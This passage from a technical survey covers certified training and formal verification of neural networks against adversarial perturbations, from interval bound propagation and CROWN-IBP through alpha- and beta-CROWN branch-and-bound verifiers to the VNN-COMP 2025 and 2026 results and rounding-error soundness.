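"Scaling provable adversarial defenses" (2018) introduced cascades, sequences of networks in which each new network trains only on the examples the earlier ones cannot certify. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel, the cascade lowered the certified error to 36.41% but raised the clean error from 31.72% to 35.93%.

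### A second network that predicts the dual variables

The Lagrangian dual of March 2018 gives a valid bound for any choice of multipliers, but finding good ones takes many iterations per image. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) uses a second neural network, the "verifier", to predict them from the correct label and the activations of the classifier, or "predictor". A poor prediction loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. Both networks train together on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a penalty based on the dual bound, so the verifier learns to tighten the bound and the predictor learns to be easier to verify.

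Dvijotham and colleagues argue that a neural network could not be used to predict the variables in Wong and Kolter's dual, because its approximate output would violate the constraints on them. The objection is weaker than it sounds, since the network could output the values of α, which only have to lie between 0 and 1.

Dvijotham and colleagues' method matched Wong and Kolter's MNIST result after six minutes of training, which they estimate is about 25 times faster after allowing for their faster graphics card. Their best MNIST network had a certified error of 4.44% at ε = 0.1, compared with Wong and Kolter's 5.82%. On CIFAR-10, they reached a certified error of 73.33% at ε = 0.03 (just under 8/255).

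One of their control experiments now looks more important than the main result. It replaced the verifier with a "constant verifier" that always outputs zero, which reduces the bound to IBP. The table shows the certified errors calculated directly from each verifier's multipliers, with all the weight on the penalty term.

| Dataset | ε | Constant verifier | Best learned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
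| MNIST | 0.1 | 5.00% | 4.44% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 45.92% | 41.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 72.21% | 70.79% |

The learned multipliers helped on every dataset, but on MNIST even the constant verifier had a lower certified error than Wong and Kolter's network of comparable architecture.

### Training on interval bounds

Later in 2018, much of the same DeepMind group dropped the second network altogether. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained on interval bounds alone. Earlier groups had tried this with less success, and Gowal and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss and the training schedule. Their loss is

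κ·(ordinary loss) + (1 − κ)·(robust loss from IBP).

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2, so the network first learns to classify and then to be robust. The radius ε starts at 0 and grows slowly to its target. Experiments showed that ε had to increase gradually. Interval bounds on an untrained network are so loose that using the full radius from the start would give the optimiser little useful signal.

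On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training. Wong and colleagues' method took about two minutes per epoch, even with random projections.

The results were also better in most settings. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the certified error fell to 8.05%, from the 43.10% that Wong and colleagues had reported in their main experiments. The exception was CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the certified error was 49.98%, compared with 46.11% for Wong and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Its certified error at ε = 1/255 was 93.87%, lower than the 99.9% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. However, the network misclassified 84.04% of the unaltered images, compared with 48.84% for an ordinary network.

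Gowal and colleagues calculated most of their certified errors with an exact solver, and used linear programs when it ran out of time. IBP alone gave close to the same errors on these networks, with 8.21% for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 55.88% for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. IBP is nearly useless on networks with ordinary training, so training must have changed the weights in ways that tightened its bounds.

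In a follow-up, *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed how specific this adaptation is by computing the certified errors of IBP-trained networks with other bounds.

| Dataset | ε | IBP | CROWN | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
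| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

The bounds that are normally tighter certify fewer images here, and far fewer at large radii. The cause is the single lower line, which can drop below zero, as Fast-Lin's did for h1. The triangle relaxation itself lies inside the interval box, so solving the full linear program would give bounds at least as tight as IBP's.

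### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of bound in CROWN-IBP. It runs IBP forward to get the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron, then runs CROWN's backward pass once, from the margins to the input.

CROWN-IBP avoids CROWN's separate backward passes for the hidden layers. For L layers of n neurons, it takes about Ln² operations per class, as many as an ordinary forward pass, while CROWN takes about L²n³. Its backward pass also starts from a small matrix with one row per class, which suits GPU convolution routines.

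The loss uses a mixture of the two margin bounds,

(1 − β)·(IBP bound) + β·(CROWN-IBP bound).

Any mixture with β between 0 and 1 is valid, because a weighted average of two lower bounds is still a lower bound. In the running example, the bounds on margin A are −2.5 and 0.5, so β = 1/2 gives −1. Training usually starts with β = 1, when IBP is at its loosest, and lowers β to 0 as ε grows, so the network ends up training on IBP alone. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout, because the tighter bound worked better at small radii.

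The table compares the CIFAR-10 results of the four methods for single networks, without cascades.

| Training method | Clean error, 2/255 | Certified error, 2/255 | Clean error, 8/255 | Certified error, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual network with random projections | 31.72% | 46.11% | 71.33% | 78.22% |
| Learned dual variables (ε = 0.03) | – | – | 51.36% | 73.33% |
| IBP | 29.84% | 49.98% | 50.51% | 67.96% |
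| CROWN-IBP | 28.48% | 46.03% | 54.02% | 66.94% |

According to Zhang and colleagues, who asked Gowal's group about the IBP result at 8/255, that network was also trained on an adversarial loss that Gowal's paper did not mention. Without that loss, the certified error was 72.91%, so CROWN-IBP's improvement at 8/255 is larger than the table suggests. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP's lead over the dual network is negligible, and the cascade of Wong and colleagues still had a much lower certified error than CROWN-IBP.

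CROWN-IBP was also more stable than IBP. Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with each method. In one setting, the worst IBP network had a certified error of 97.93%, while the worst CROWN-IBP network had 76.66%. Training with CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with IBP. The largest CIFAR-10 network needed about 25 hours on four GPUs, compared with 11 hours for IBP. For one MNIST network, training through the dual network with random projections took 44 times as long as CROWN-IBP.

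Networks trained for small radii could overfit. One MNIST network trained with CROWN-IBP at ε = 0.1 had a certified error of 0.01% on its training images but 5.63% on test images. A mild penalty on the size of the weights reduced the certified test error to 3.60%. Wong and Kolter's bound itself imposes a similar penalty, which may be why it stayed competitive at small radii and fell behind at large ones.

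### Bounds for any architecture

By 2020, researchers had extended backward linear bounds to residual networks, recurrent networks and Transformers, but each extension needed its own derivation and code. Xu, Shi and colleagues automated this work in a library called auto_LiRPA, which they presented in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis", their name for the whole family of methods. They compare the library to automatic differentiation, which had already freed researchers from deriving gradients by hand.

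The library treats a network as a graph of operations. Each type of operation has a rule that turns linear bounds on its output into linear bounds on its inputs. The backward pass applies these rules through the graph, starting at the output. When a value feeds several later operations, the algorithm adds up the coefficients from all of them before continuing.

Waiting to relax a ReLU until the coefficients from all paths have been added can tighten the bound, as well as keep the backward pass in order. Suppose a ReLU's output reaches the margin along one path with coefficient 1 and along another with coefficient −1. The coefficients sum to 0, so the ReLU drops out. Relaxing the two paths separately would use the ReLU's lower line for one and its upper line for the other, and the gap between the lines would loosen the bound unnecessarily.

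Xu and colleagues also introduced loss fusion, which removes CROWN-IBP's dependence on the number of classes. CROWN-IBP's backward pass carries one row of coefficients for each rival class, or nine rows for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. Loss fusion makes the loss itself the last operation in the graph and bounds that single number, so one row is enough. They report that loss fusion made training two orders of magnitude more efficient and allowed the first training with linear relaxations on Tiny ImageNet and downscaled ImageNet. They also trained networks with certificates on architectures such as DenseNet, ResNeXt and the Transformer.

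The perturbation can apply to text or to a network's weights, as well as to images. In one application, an attacker replaces words in a sentence with synonyms, and dynamic programming finds the combination of replacements that is worst for the final linear bound. In another, the weights are perturbed, and the bounds help train a network whose loss provably changes little under those perturbations.

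### Why looser bounds train better networks

Training with a tighter bound often does not produce better networks, even though a tighter bound is closer to the worst-case loss that robust training is supposed to reduce. Several groups had noticed this before *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović and colleagues, 2021) gave the puzzle its name. The paper compares relaxations and finds that IBP-trained networks reach higher certified robustness than networks trained with tighter ones.

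One explanation is that a tight relaxation is not enough, because gradient descent also needs a loss that changes continuously and predictably as the weights change. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) summarises three objections to tight relaxations: discontinuity, lack of smoothness, and sensitivity to small changes in the weights, a rough measure of how many local minima the loss has.

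Discontinuity already appears in the running example. With the adjustable bias b, CROWN's adaptive rule switches the lower slope at h1 from 0 to 1 at b = 0. The bounds on margin A are then:

| b | True minimum | IBP | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | −2.5 | −1.94 | −2.5 |
| Just below 0 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
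| 2 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

CROWN's bound is exact for b ≥ 0. Just below 0 it drops by 2, and its gradient is zero for all lower b, so the gradient can't guide an optimiser that starts at b = −0.5 to the much better bound nearby.

Fast-Lin's bound has no such jump, so discontinuity cannot explain why training with it falls behind IBP. Sensitivity is the more likely reason. Fast-Lin's slopes are fractions that depend on l and u, and in a deep network these depend in turn on the slopes of every earlier layer. The bound can therefore be a very complicated function of a weight near the input. IBP's bound is continuous and, as a function of any single weight, consists of straight pieces. Zhang and colleagues similarly observe that IBP amounts to training a slightly enlarged ReLU network, which is a problem that standard optimisers handle well. (The example also shows a weakness of IBP, which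 gives no gradient for b at all. It can improve margin A only by changing other weights.)

An older explanation, which Zhang and colleagues conjectured after training a small MNIST network, was that linear relaxations regularise the network too strongly. One layer's weights stopped growing and later shrank under Wong and colleagues' method, but kept growing under CROWN-IBP. The conjecture seems to conflict with the usual argument, repeated in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing*, that a tighter bound overestimates the worst-case loss less and so should regularise less. The weights in this one small network could also have shrunk because the optimiser was stuck in a poor region.

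IBP itself has a strong regularising effect. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) derived the conditions under which interval bounds are exact for networks without activation functions, then showed that their findings carry over to ReLU networks. In a two-layer linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the true range of the outputs depends on the absolute values of the entries of W₂W₁, but interval arithmetic uses |W₂||W₁|. The two agree only if no positive and negative terms cancel within any entry of W₂W₁.

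Margin A violates this condition. When h1 is on, x1 reaches the margin through h1 with weight 1 and through h3 with weight −1. The true effect is 0, but IBP adds the absolute values and gets 2. Training on IBP therefore discourages the network from subtracting one feature from another when both respond to the same pixel. This severely restricts an image classifier, and Mao and colleagues suggest it may explain the loss of clean accuracy. They also found that IBP-based training makes interval bounds much tighter, while other methods do not.

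If tight relaxations train poorly because of the shape of the loss, smoothing the loss should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which turns jumps into slopes. With b = −0.5 and random changes of standard deviation 0.5, the average of CROWN's bound on margin A has a gradient of about 1.1 instead of 0, and it points towards the better bound. Smoothing requires extra computation or gives noisier gradients, because each sampled set of weights needs its own bounds. The paper argues that smoothing makes training with tight relaxations work, which would support Jovanović and colleagues' account. IBP's success remains just as odd, however, because the leading methods still build on interval bounds.

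### Unsound training and sound checking

Those leading methods also deliberately make the interval bounds unsound. According to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing*, this tightens the bounds and weakens their regularising effect, which improves performance.

One way to make the training loss less pessimistic is to propagate a smaller box through the network than the set of inputs the certificate must cover. In the running example, IBP gives a bound of −0.2 on margin B over the whole box and 0.8 over a box of radius 1/2. The second bound does not cover inputs outside the smaller box, but training on it puts less pressure on the network to give up clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues found that the tightness of the network's interval bounds depends more on the size of the propagated box than on the radius of the intended certificate.

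Random projections had already shown that the training loss need not be a proof, as long as the final check is sound. But a network trained on a weaker restriction is harder to verify, and IBP alone may no longer certify it. The final check therefore uses a stronger verifier, usually α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN-style bounds with a branching search. As a result, backward linear bounds have largely moved from training to the final check.

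Two papers from 2026 try to recover more accuracy through distillation, in which a student network learns partly by imitating a teacher network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses teachers that resist attacks in practice but lack certificates. Its method, CC-Dist, adds noticeable computation at training or verification time. According to the paper, its gains are comparable to those of the best algorithmic improvements in the area, such as CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* proposes a related method, AD-CERT, with a seven-layer convolutional network as both teacher and student. It covers CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255 and uses α,β-CROWN to certify the results.

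At 8/255, Lipschitz-based methods have outperformed ReLU networks of this kind. *Learning Better Certified Models* calls them "the unquestioned state-of-the-art" in that setting and therefore leaves it out of its comparison with earlier work. These methods design the network so that its outputs cannot change faster than a known rate. Dividing the margin by that rate gives a certificate, so neither training nor the final check needs a CROWN-style bound.

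Certified training still greatly reduces clean accuracy, and the reduction grows steeply with the radius. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training gave a clean error of 16.66% on CIFAR-10. The CROWN-IBP networks with the lowest certified errors had clean errors of 28.48% at 2/255 and 54.02% at 8/255. Giving the ordinary loss more weight at 8/255 lowered the clean error to 45.47% but raised the certified error from 66.94% to 69.55%.

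## Optimised slopes, branching and GPUs, 2020 to 2026

The verifiers that now check certified networks still use CROWN's backward pass, but they also search for good slopes and over on/off cases. Together, these searches may take thousands of passes for a single image, which graphics processors (GPUs) make practical.

### Why a backward pass suits a GPU

A GPU applies the same arithmetic to many numbers at once, which suits a backward pass because it consists almost entirely of matrix products. In a convolutional network, each product becomes a transposed convolution, which backpropagation also uses. Software for training networks already runs both matrix products and transposed convolutions efficiently. The simplex method is harder to parallelise because each step depends on the one before. General solvers also tend to treat a convolution as one large matrix, without exploiting its repeated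 structure.

A verifier can run many passes together. It can stack several images, as in training, and rows of coefficients, one for each rival class or hidden neuron. After splitting a problem into cases, it can also stack the cases, because they share the same weights and differ only in their bounds and slopes.

Memory limits the backward pass. To bound every neuron in a layer, the pass carries one row of coefficients per neuron, and each row has an entry for every neuron in the layer the pass has reached. For two layers of 32,768 neurons (32 channels of 32 × 32 pixels), that is about a billion coefficients, which take up 4.3 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic for one image and the lower bounds alone. A convolutional neuron sees only part of the previous layer, so software that exploits this can store less. De Palma and colleagues note that the bounds on hidden neurons can easily become the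 bottleneck. Verifiers therefore usually compute these bounds with a method that needs less computation and use the more demanding one only for the margin.

### A dual solver built for GPUs

A group at Oxford and DeepMind designed a solver for GPUs in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*. It starts from the triangle relaxation and cuts the network into pieces. The first piece contains the input box and the first linear layer, and every other piece contains one layer of ReLUs and the linear layer after it. Neighbouring pieces share a vector of pre-activations. The method gives each piece its own copy and adds the difference between the copies to the objective, weighted by Lagrange multipliers.

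Once the multipliers are fixed, the pieces are independent, and each has a closed-form solution that takes only a forward and a backward pass. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. For margin B, the result is the function D(μ1, μ2) worked out for the 2018 dual. The decomposition has fewer variables to search over because the other multipliers are already at their best values.

The group tried to find good Lagrange multipliers with both the supergradient method that Dvijotham and colleagues had used and a proximal method, which adds a penalty on the squared difference between the copies. The proximal method's iterations take longer, but a formula gives the best step size for each one.

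On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with the same average time for each iterative method, the supergradient solver consistently found tighter bounds than the 2018 dual, and the proximal solver's bounds were tighter still on average. Gurobi found the exact optimum but was extremely slow. Stopping it early made its bounds much worse without saving a comparable amount of time, because each simplex step takes so long.

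The group also used these solvers inside branch and bound, which splits an unstable neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case and computes a lower bound on the margin for each. It discards a case once its bound is positive and splits the others again. The property holds when no cases remain, and it fails if the search finds an input with a negative margin. The table gives average times on three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, with the share of problems that reached the one-hour limit in brackets.

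| Bounding method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,589 s (10.6%) | 2,912 s (50.7%) | 3,007 s (54.0%) |
| 2018 dual | 427 s (6.5%) | 1,049 s (20.0%) | 509 s (9.6%) |
| Decomposition, supergradient | 377 s (5.8%) | 920 s (18.0%) | 390 s (7.2%) |
| Decomposition, proximal | 369 s (5.8%) | 891 s (18.0%) | 385 s (6.8%) |

Gurobi solved one case at a time on one CPU, while the dual methods solved 200 or 300 cases at once on a GPU. Replacing Gurobi with the 2018 dual made verification about 3 to 6 times faster, and the proximal solver then cut the remaining time by 14% to 24%. So most of the speedup came from running an approximate dual method on a GPU, and a smaller part came from the new dual.

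### Tuning the slopes with α-CROWN

CROWN fixes each lower slope by a rule. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and raises the bound by gradient ascent, using gradients that the auto_LiRPA library computes automatically. If a step takes a slope outside the range from 0 to 1, the method moves it back to the nearer end. This method is now known as α-CROWN.

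For margin B, the bound is 0.3 − |α − 1/2|, where α is the slope at h1. CROWN's rule starts the search at α = 1, where the bound is −0.2 and its gradient is −1. Two steps of size 0.25 move α to 0.75 and then to 0.5, which raises the bound to 0.05 and then to 0.3, the LP optimum. Margin A needs a slope of 1 at the same neuron, so the verifier keeps separate slopes for each margin.

(The formula in the paper minimises the lower bound over the slopes, where it should maximise. Code that followed it literally would still be sound, but it would look for the worst slopes.)

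Dvijotham and colleagues' objection about convexity applies here, so gradient ascent may not find the best slopes in a deep network. The bound would then be looser but still valid.

With fixed pre-activation bounds, α-CROWN cannot beat the LP optimum. But backward passes also compute the pre-activation bounds, and Xu and colleagues optimise the slopes in those passes too. To see the effect, suppose the network continues with h4 = ReLU(margin B), and the quantity to bound is

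margin C = margin B − h4 + 0.1.

(A skip connection can carry margin B past h4 to the output.) Margin B is always positive, so h4 equals it and margin C is always 0.1. With CROWN's slope of 1 at h1, however, the lower bound on h4's input is −0.2. The exact upper bound is 4.8. With these bounds h4 counts as unstable, and the upper side of its triangle is

h4 ≤ 0.96·(margin B) + 0.192.

An LP solver puts h4 on this line and margin B at its relaxed minimum of 0.3, which gives −0.08 for margin C, so the LP fails to certify it. Changing the slope at h1 to 1/2 raises the lower bound on h4's input to 0.3. h4 is then stable, its triangle disappears, and the bound on margin C is exactly 0.1.

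The LP solver cannot make this change because l and u are constants in its constraints, and turning them into variables would make the problem nonlinear. Solving separate LPs for h4's input first would also show that h4 is stable. That is the full procedure behind Salman and colleagues' barrier, and α-CROWN cannot produce tighter bounds than it does.

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an LP built on unoptimised bounds was at first much tighter than the backward pass, but gradient ascent on the slopes soon made the backward pass tighter. A new LP built on the optimised bounds was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN.

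### When splitting is not enough

Xu and colleagues then used α-CROWN inside branch and bound. When they split a neuron, they set its lower bound to zero in one case and its upper bound to zero in the other, which makes its ReLU linear in both. But their backward pass does not otherwise enforce the split, so it still minimises over the whole input box, including inputs outside the case being bounded.

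With h1 off and h2 on, margin B is 1.8 − (x1 − x2), and its minimum over the box is −0.2, at (1, −1). But h1 is on at that input, so the point lies outside the case. The true minimum within the case is 0.8, but the verifier has no neurons left to split and cannot finish the proof.

Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete. They attribute this mainly to cases where no input can satisfy all the splits but the backward pass does not detect the contradiction. The example shows that the problem can also arise when the splits are compatible, since the input (−0.5, −1) turns h1 off and h2 on.

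Their remedy was to call an LP solver, which keeps the split constraints, as a last resort. In the experiments, they called it when 12,000 cases were open. If the LP solver eliminated a case, they also tried it on the parent case, because eliminating the parent removes the whole branch.

They compared their verifier with others on the same three CIFAR-10 architectures. Every method had one CPU, one GPU and an hour per problem, although the LP-based method could not use the GPU.

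| Bounding method | Base network, hard problems | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 2,875 s (35.2%) | 3,326 s (50.3%) | 2,855 s (54.0%) |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 628 s (13.4%) | 511 s (11.4%) | 230 s (4.4%) |
| α-CROWN, with LPs as a last resort | 634 s (13.0%) | 375 s (8.5%) | 82 s (1.6%) |

(The decomposition solver ran faster here than in its own paper, so times from the two tables are not comparable.)

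On the hard problems, the α-CROWN verifier processed an average of 96,755 branches per problem, at about 150 per second, compared with 1,843 for the LP-based verifier, at fewer than one per second. This speed more than made up for any looseness in the individual bounds. Lagrangian decomposition did as well as α-CROWN on these problems, but on the deep network α-CROWN was nearly three times faster and needed 1,439 branches, compared with 6,721 for decomposition. Tighter pre-activation bounds are a likely reason, since they matter more in deeper networks.

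### Keeping the split in the backward pass with β-CROWN

In *Beta-CROWN* (2021), Wang and colleagues put the missing constraint back. If a case requires a neuron to be on, its pre-activation z is at least 0, so subtracting βz from the margin can only lower it, for any β ≥ 0. If the case requires the neuron to be off, z is at most 0 and adding βz can only lower the margin. For a split neuron whose output has coefficient a, the backward pass therefore uses the following coefficient on z:

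- a − β if the neuron is on
- β if the neuron is off.

The rest of the pass is unchanged. The number β is a Lagrange multiplier for the split. By weak duality, every nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune β and the slopes together by gradient ascent.

Splitting h1 in margin B gives two cases. With the usual upper line for h2, the linear lower bounds are

on: (0.5 − β)x1 + (1.5 − β)x2 + 1.8 − β

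off: (β − 0.5)x1 + (β + 0.5)x2 + 0.8 + β.

Their minima over the input box are:

| β | h1 on | h1 off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With β = 0, the split doesn't help, because both halves have the same bound as CROWN gave before the split. Setting β = 0.5 for both halves shows that they are safe, which certifies margin B.

But α-CROWN also gets 0.3 without splitting. The gap to the true minimum of 0.8 comes from the triangle for h2, so h2 is the better neuron to split. If h2 is on, a slope of 1 at h1 gives margin B ≥ 2x2 + 2.8, which is at least 0.8. If it is off, a slope of 0 gives at least 1.8. Splitting h2 therefore finds the exact minimum with two cases.

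A good branching rule can save a lot of computation. BaBSR, the rule that Xu and colleagues used, scores each neuron by estimating how much splitting it would improve the bound. De Palma and colleagues combine a quickly computed score of this kind with fast dual bounds. They report that their complete system, BaDNB, cut average verification times by factors of up to 50.

The multipliers also remove the obstacle to completeness. In the stuck case, with h1 off and h2 on, adding z1 with β = 1 gives

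1.8 − (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 + 1) = 2x2 + 2.8,

which is at least 0.8. More generally, once every unstable neuron is split, each case is a linear program, and the best multipliers give its exact minimum.

Contradictory cases disappear as well. Suppose one split requires x1 + x2 + 1 ≤ 0 and another requires x1 + x2 ≥ 0. Giving both constraints the same multiplier β adds

β(x1 + x2 + 1) − β(x1 + x2) = β

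to the bound. This can grow without limit, so the bound eventually becomes positive and the verifier discards the case. Branch and bound is then complete without an LP solver, provided that gradient ascent gets close enough to the best multipliers.

### Cutting planes and clipping

GCP-CROWN (2022) applies the same method to cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that every real run of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. Each cut gets a nonnegative multiplier in the backward pass. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' inequality h2 ≤ x1 + 1, which gave the exact minimum of margin B without a split, can serve as a cut with a multiplier of 1. Finding useful cuts is the hard part, and GCP-CROWN gets them from a mixed-integer solver, which can run on the CPU while the GPU computes bounds.

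A method from 2025, Clip-and-Verify, instead removes parts of the input region that no longer need checking. It also tightens the pre-activation bounds on what remains. CROWN's bound on margin B shows how a failed proof can still be useful here. The linear function behind it is

0.5x1 + 1.5x2 + 1.8,

which is zero or negative only near the corner (−1, −1). Any input with a negative margin must therefore lie in the small box where x1 ≤ −0.6 and x2 ≤ −0.86. Within this box, h1 is always off and h2 is at most 0.4, so margin B is at least 1.4. Everywhere else the original function is already positive, which completes the proof.

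Clip-and-Verify is now part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines the methods from α-CROWN onwards. Its developers report that the addition reduced both problem size and running time by more than 50% when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which serve as evidence that a controlled system is stable (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). SDP-CROWN, also from 2025, instead changes the constant term for ℓ2 perturbations.

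### Results of the 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run every verifier on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each property it proves or refutes with a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2. It won again in 2026, with 2,344.0 of 2,400 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table shows the top four tools on the 2026 regular track and SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool. The last column combines wrong answers with missing counterexamples.

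| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if all three fail. It found most of the counterexamples but only about a quarter as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. This gap roughly shows how much branching and cuts contribute, but it exaggerates their value because the designers of some benchmarks had removed the problems that CROWN could already solve.

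The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new verifier that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. It combines known techniques, including slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that the team describes as "maybe new". Vibecheck's close second place suggests that the main ideas behind α,β-CROWN are now documented well enough for others to reproduce its performance quickly.

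α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the regular track. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, although parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, had 150,528 inputs, but some of its problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. The residual networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The vision transformers had only about 70,000 because their designers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible.

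Certified training now produces some of the hardest problems. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a recent method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In all, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs reached the limit. The problem was worst on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Network | Clean error | Certified error | Timeouts |
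|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 16.46% | 33.96% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 14.63% | 39.72% | 14.33% |

The wider network appears less robust, but some of the images that timed out may well be safe. If all of them were, the wider network's error would be 25.39%, below the most optimistic figure of 27.38% for the narrower one. The comparison therefore depends on how long the verifier can run. At 8/255, only about 1.3% of the runs timed out.

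How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it computes its function. One benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites networks so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same. This makes a property harder to verify without changing whether it holds.

### Where solvers are still useful

Backward passes have not replaced linear-programming and mixed-integer solvers. α,β-CROWN still requires a Gurobi licence for some benchmarks, and NeuralSAT and Vibecheck use Gurobi too. On small networks, α,β-CROWN can hand the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, whose general search methods work well when there are few unstable neurons. Solvers also supply cuts, and they are the natural choice for finding the exact minimum of a relaxation rather than a bound that is good enough for a proof.

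The verifiers of 2017 ran a solver at every step of the search, whereas α,β-CROWN does most of the bounding with backward passes, which also prepare the problems that go to the solver. For small networks, α-CROWN first computes tight pre-activation bounds, which make the mixed-integer program much easier to solve, as they did in Tjeng and colleagues' experiments. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound, as Kaulen and colleagues had concluded the year before.

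### Rounding errors

Every proof so far assumes exact arithmetic. GPUs usually work with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the first addition rounds away the 1. A verifier could therefore compute a slightly positive bound for a margin that is slightly negative.

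The network itself has the same problem. In 2025, the competition organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the contest twice, first requiring an exact violation and then allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, so more proofs by other tools counted as wrong. Wrong or missing results rose from 2 to 20 for the verifier CORA and from 0 to 19 for the verifier NNV, while α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

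Ladner and colleagues explain that a property may hold exactly but fail once a tolerance relaxes its conditions, so a proof and a counterexample could both be correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly, but its output could miss by up to 10⁻⁴ and the tool would still receive full points. The organisers did not use these inexact counterexamples to penalise tools that had claimed a proof. They acknowledge that this is a compromise, since their reference computation also rounds its results.

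α,β-CROWN's small number of wrong answers is encouraging but weak evidence of soundness. For most problems nobody knows the right answer, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN developers created partly for this reason, contains problems with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. A verifier that claims to prove one of these problems probably has a bug. The benchmark is good for catching programming mistakes, but passing it doesn't guarantee that rounding errors are harmless on other problems.

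Careful rounding can guarantee floating-point soundness, as in DeepPoly. PyRAT's developers also claim this guarantee, though their 2026 description limits it to CPUs. Weak duality offers another approach, because any slopes between 0 and 1 and any nonnegative multipliers give valid bounds. A verifier can therefore search for them using fast, inexact arithmetic, and a separate program could then recompute the final bounds exactly, including those on the hidden neurons, for every case in the branching search. This would make the proof sound for the network in exact arithmetic, but a guarantee for the deployed network would also need to account for rounding in the network's own computations. The competition organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.
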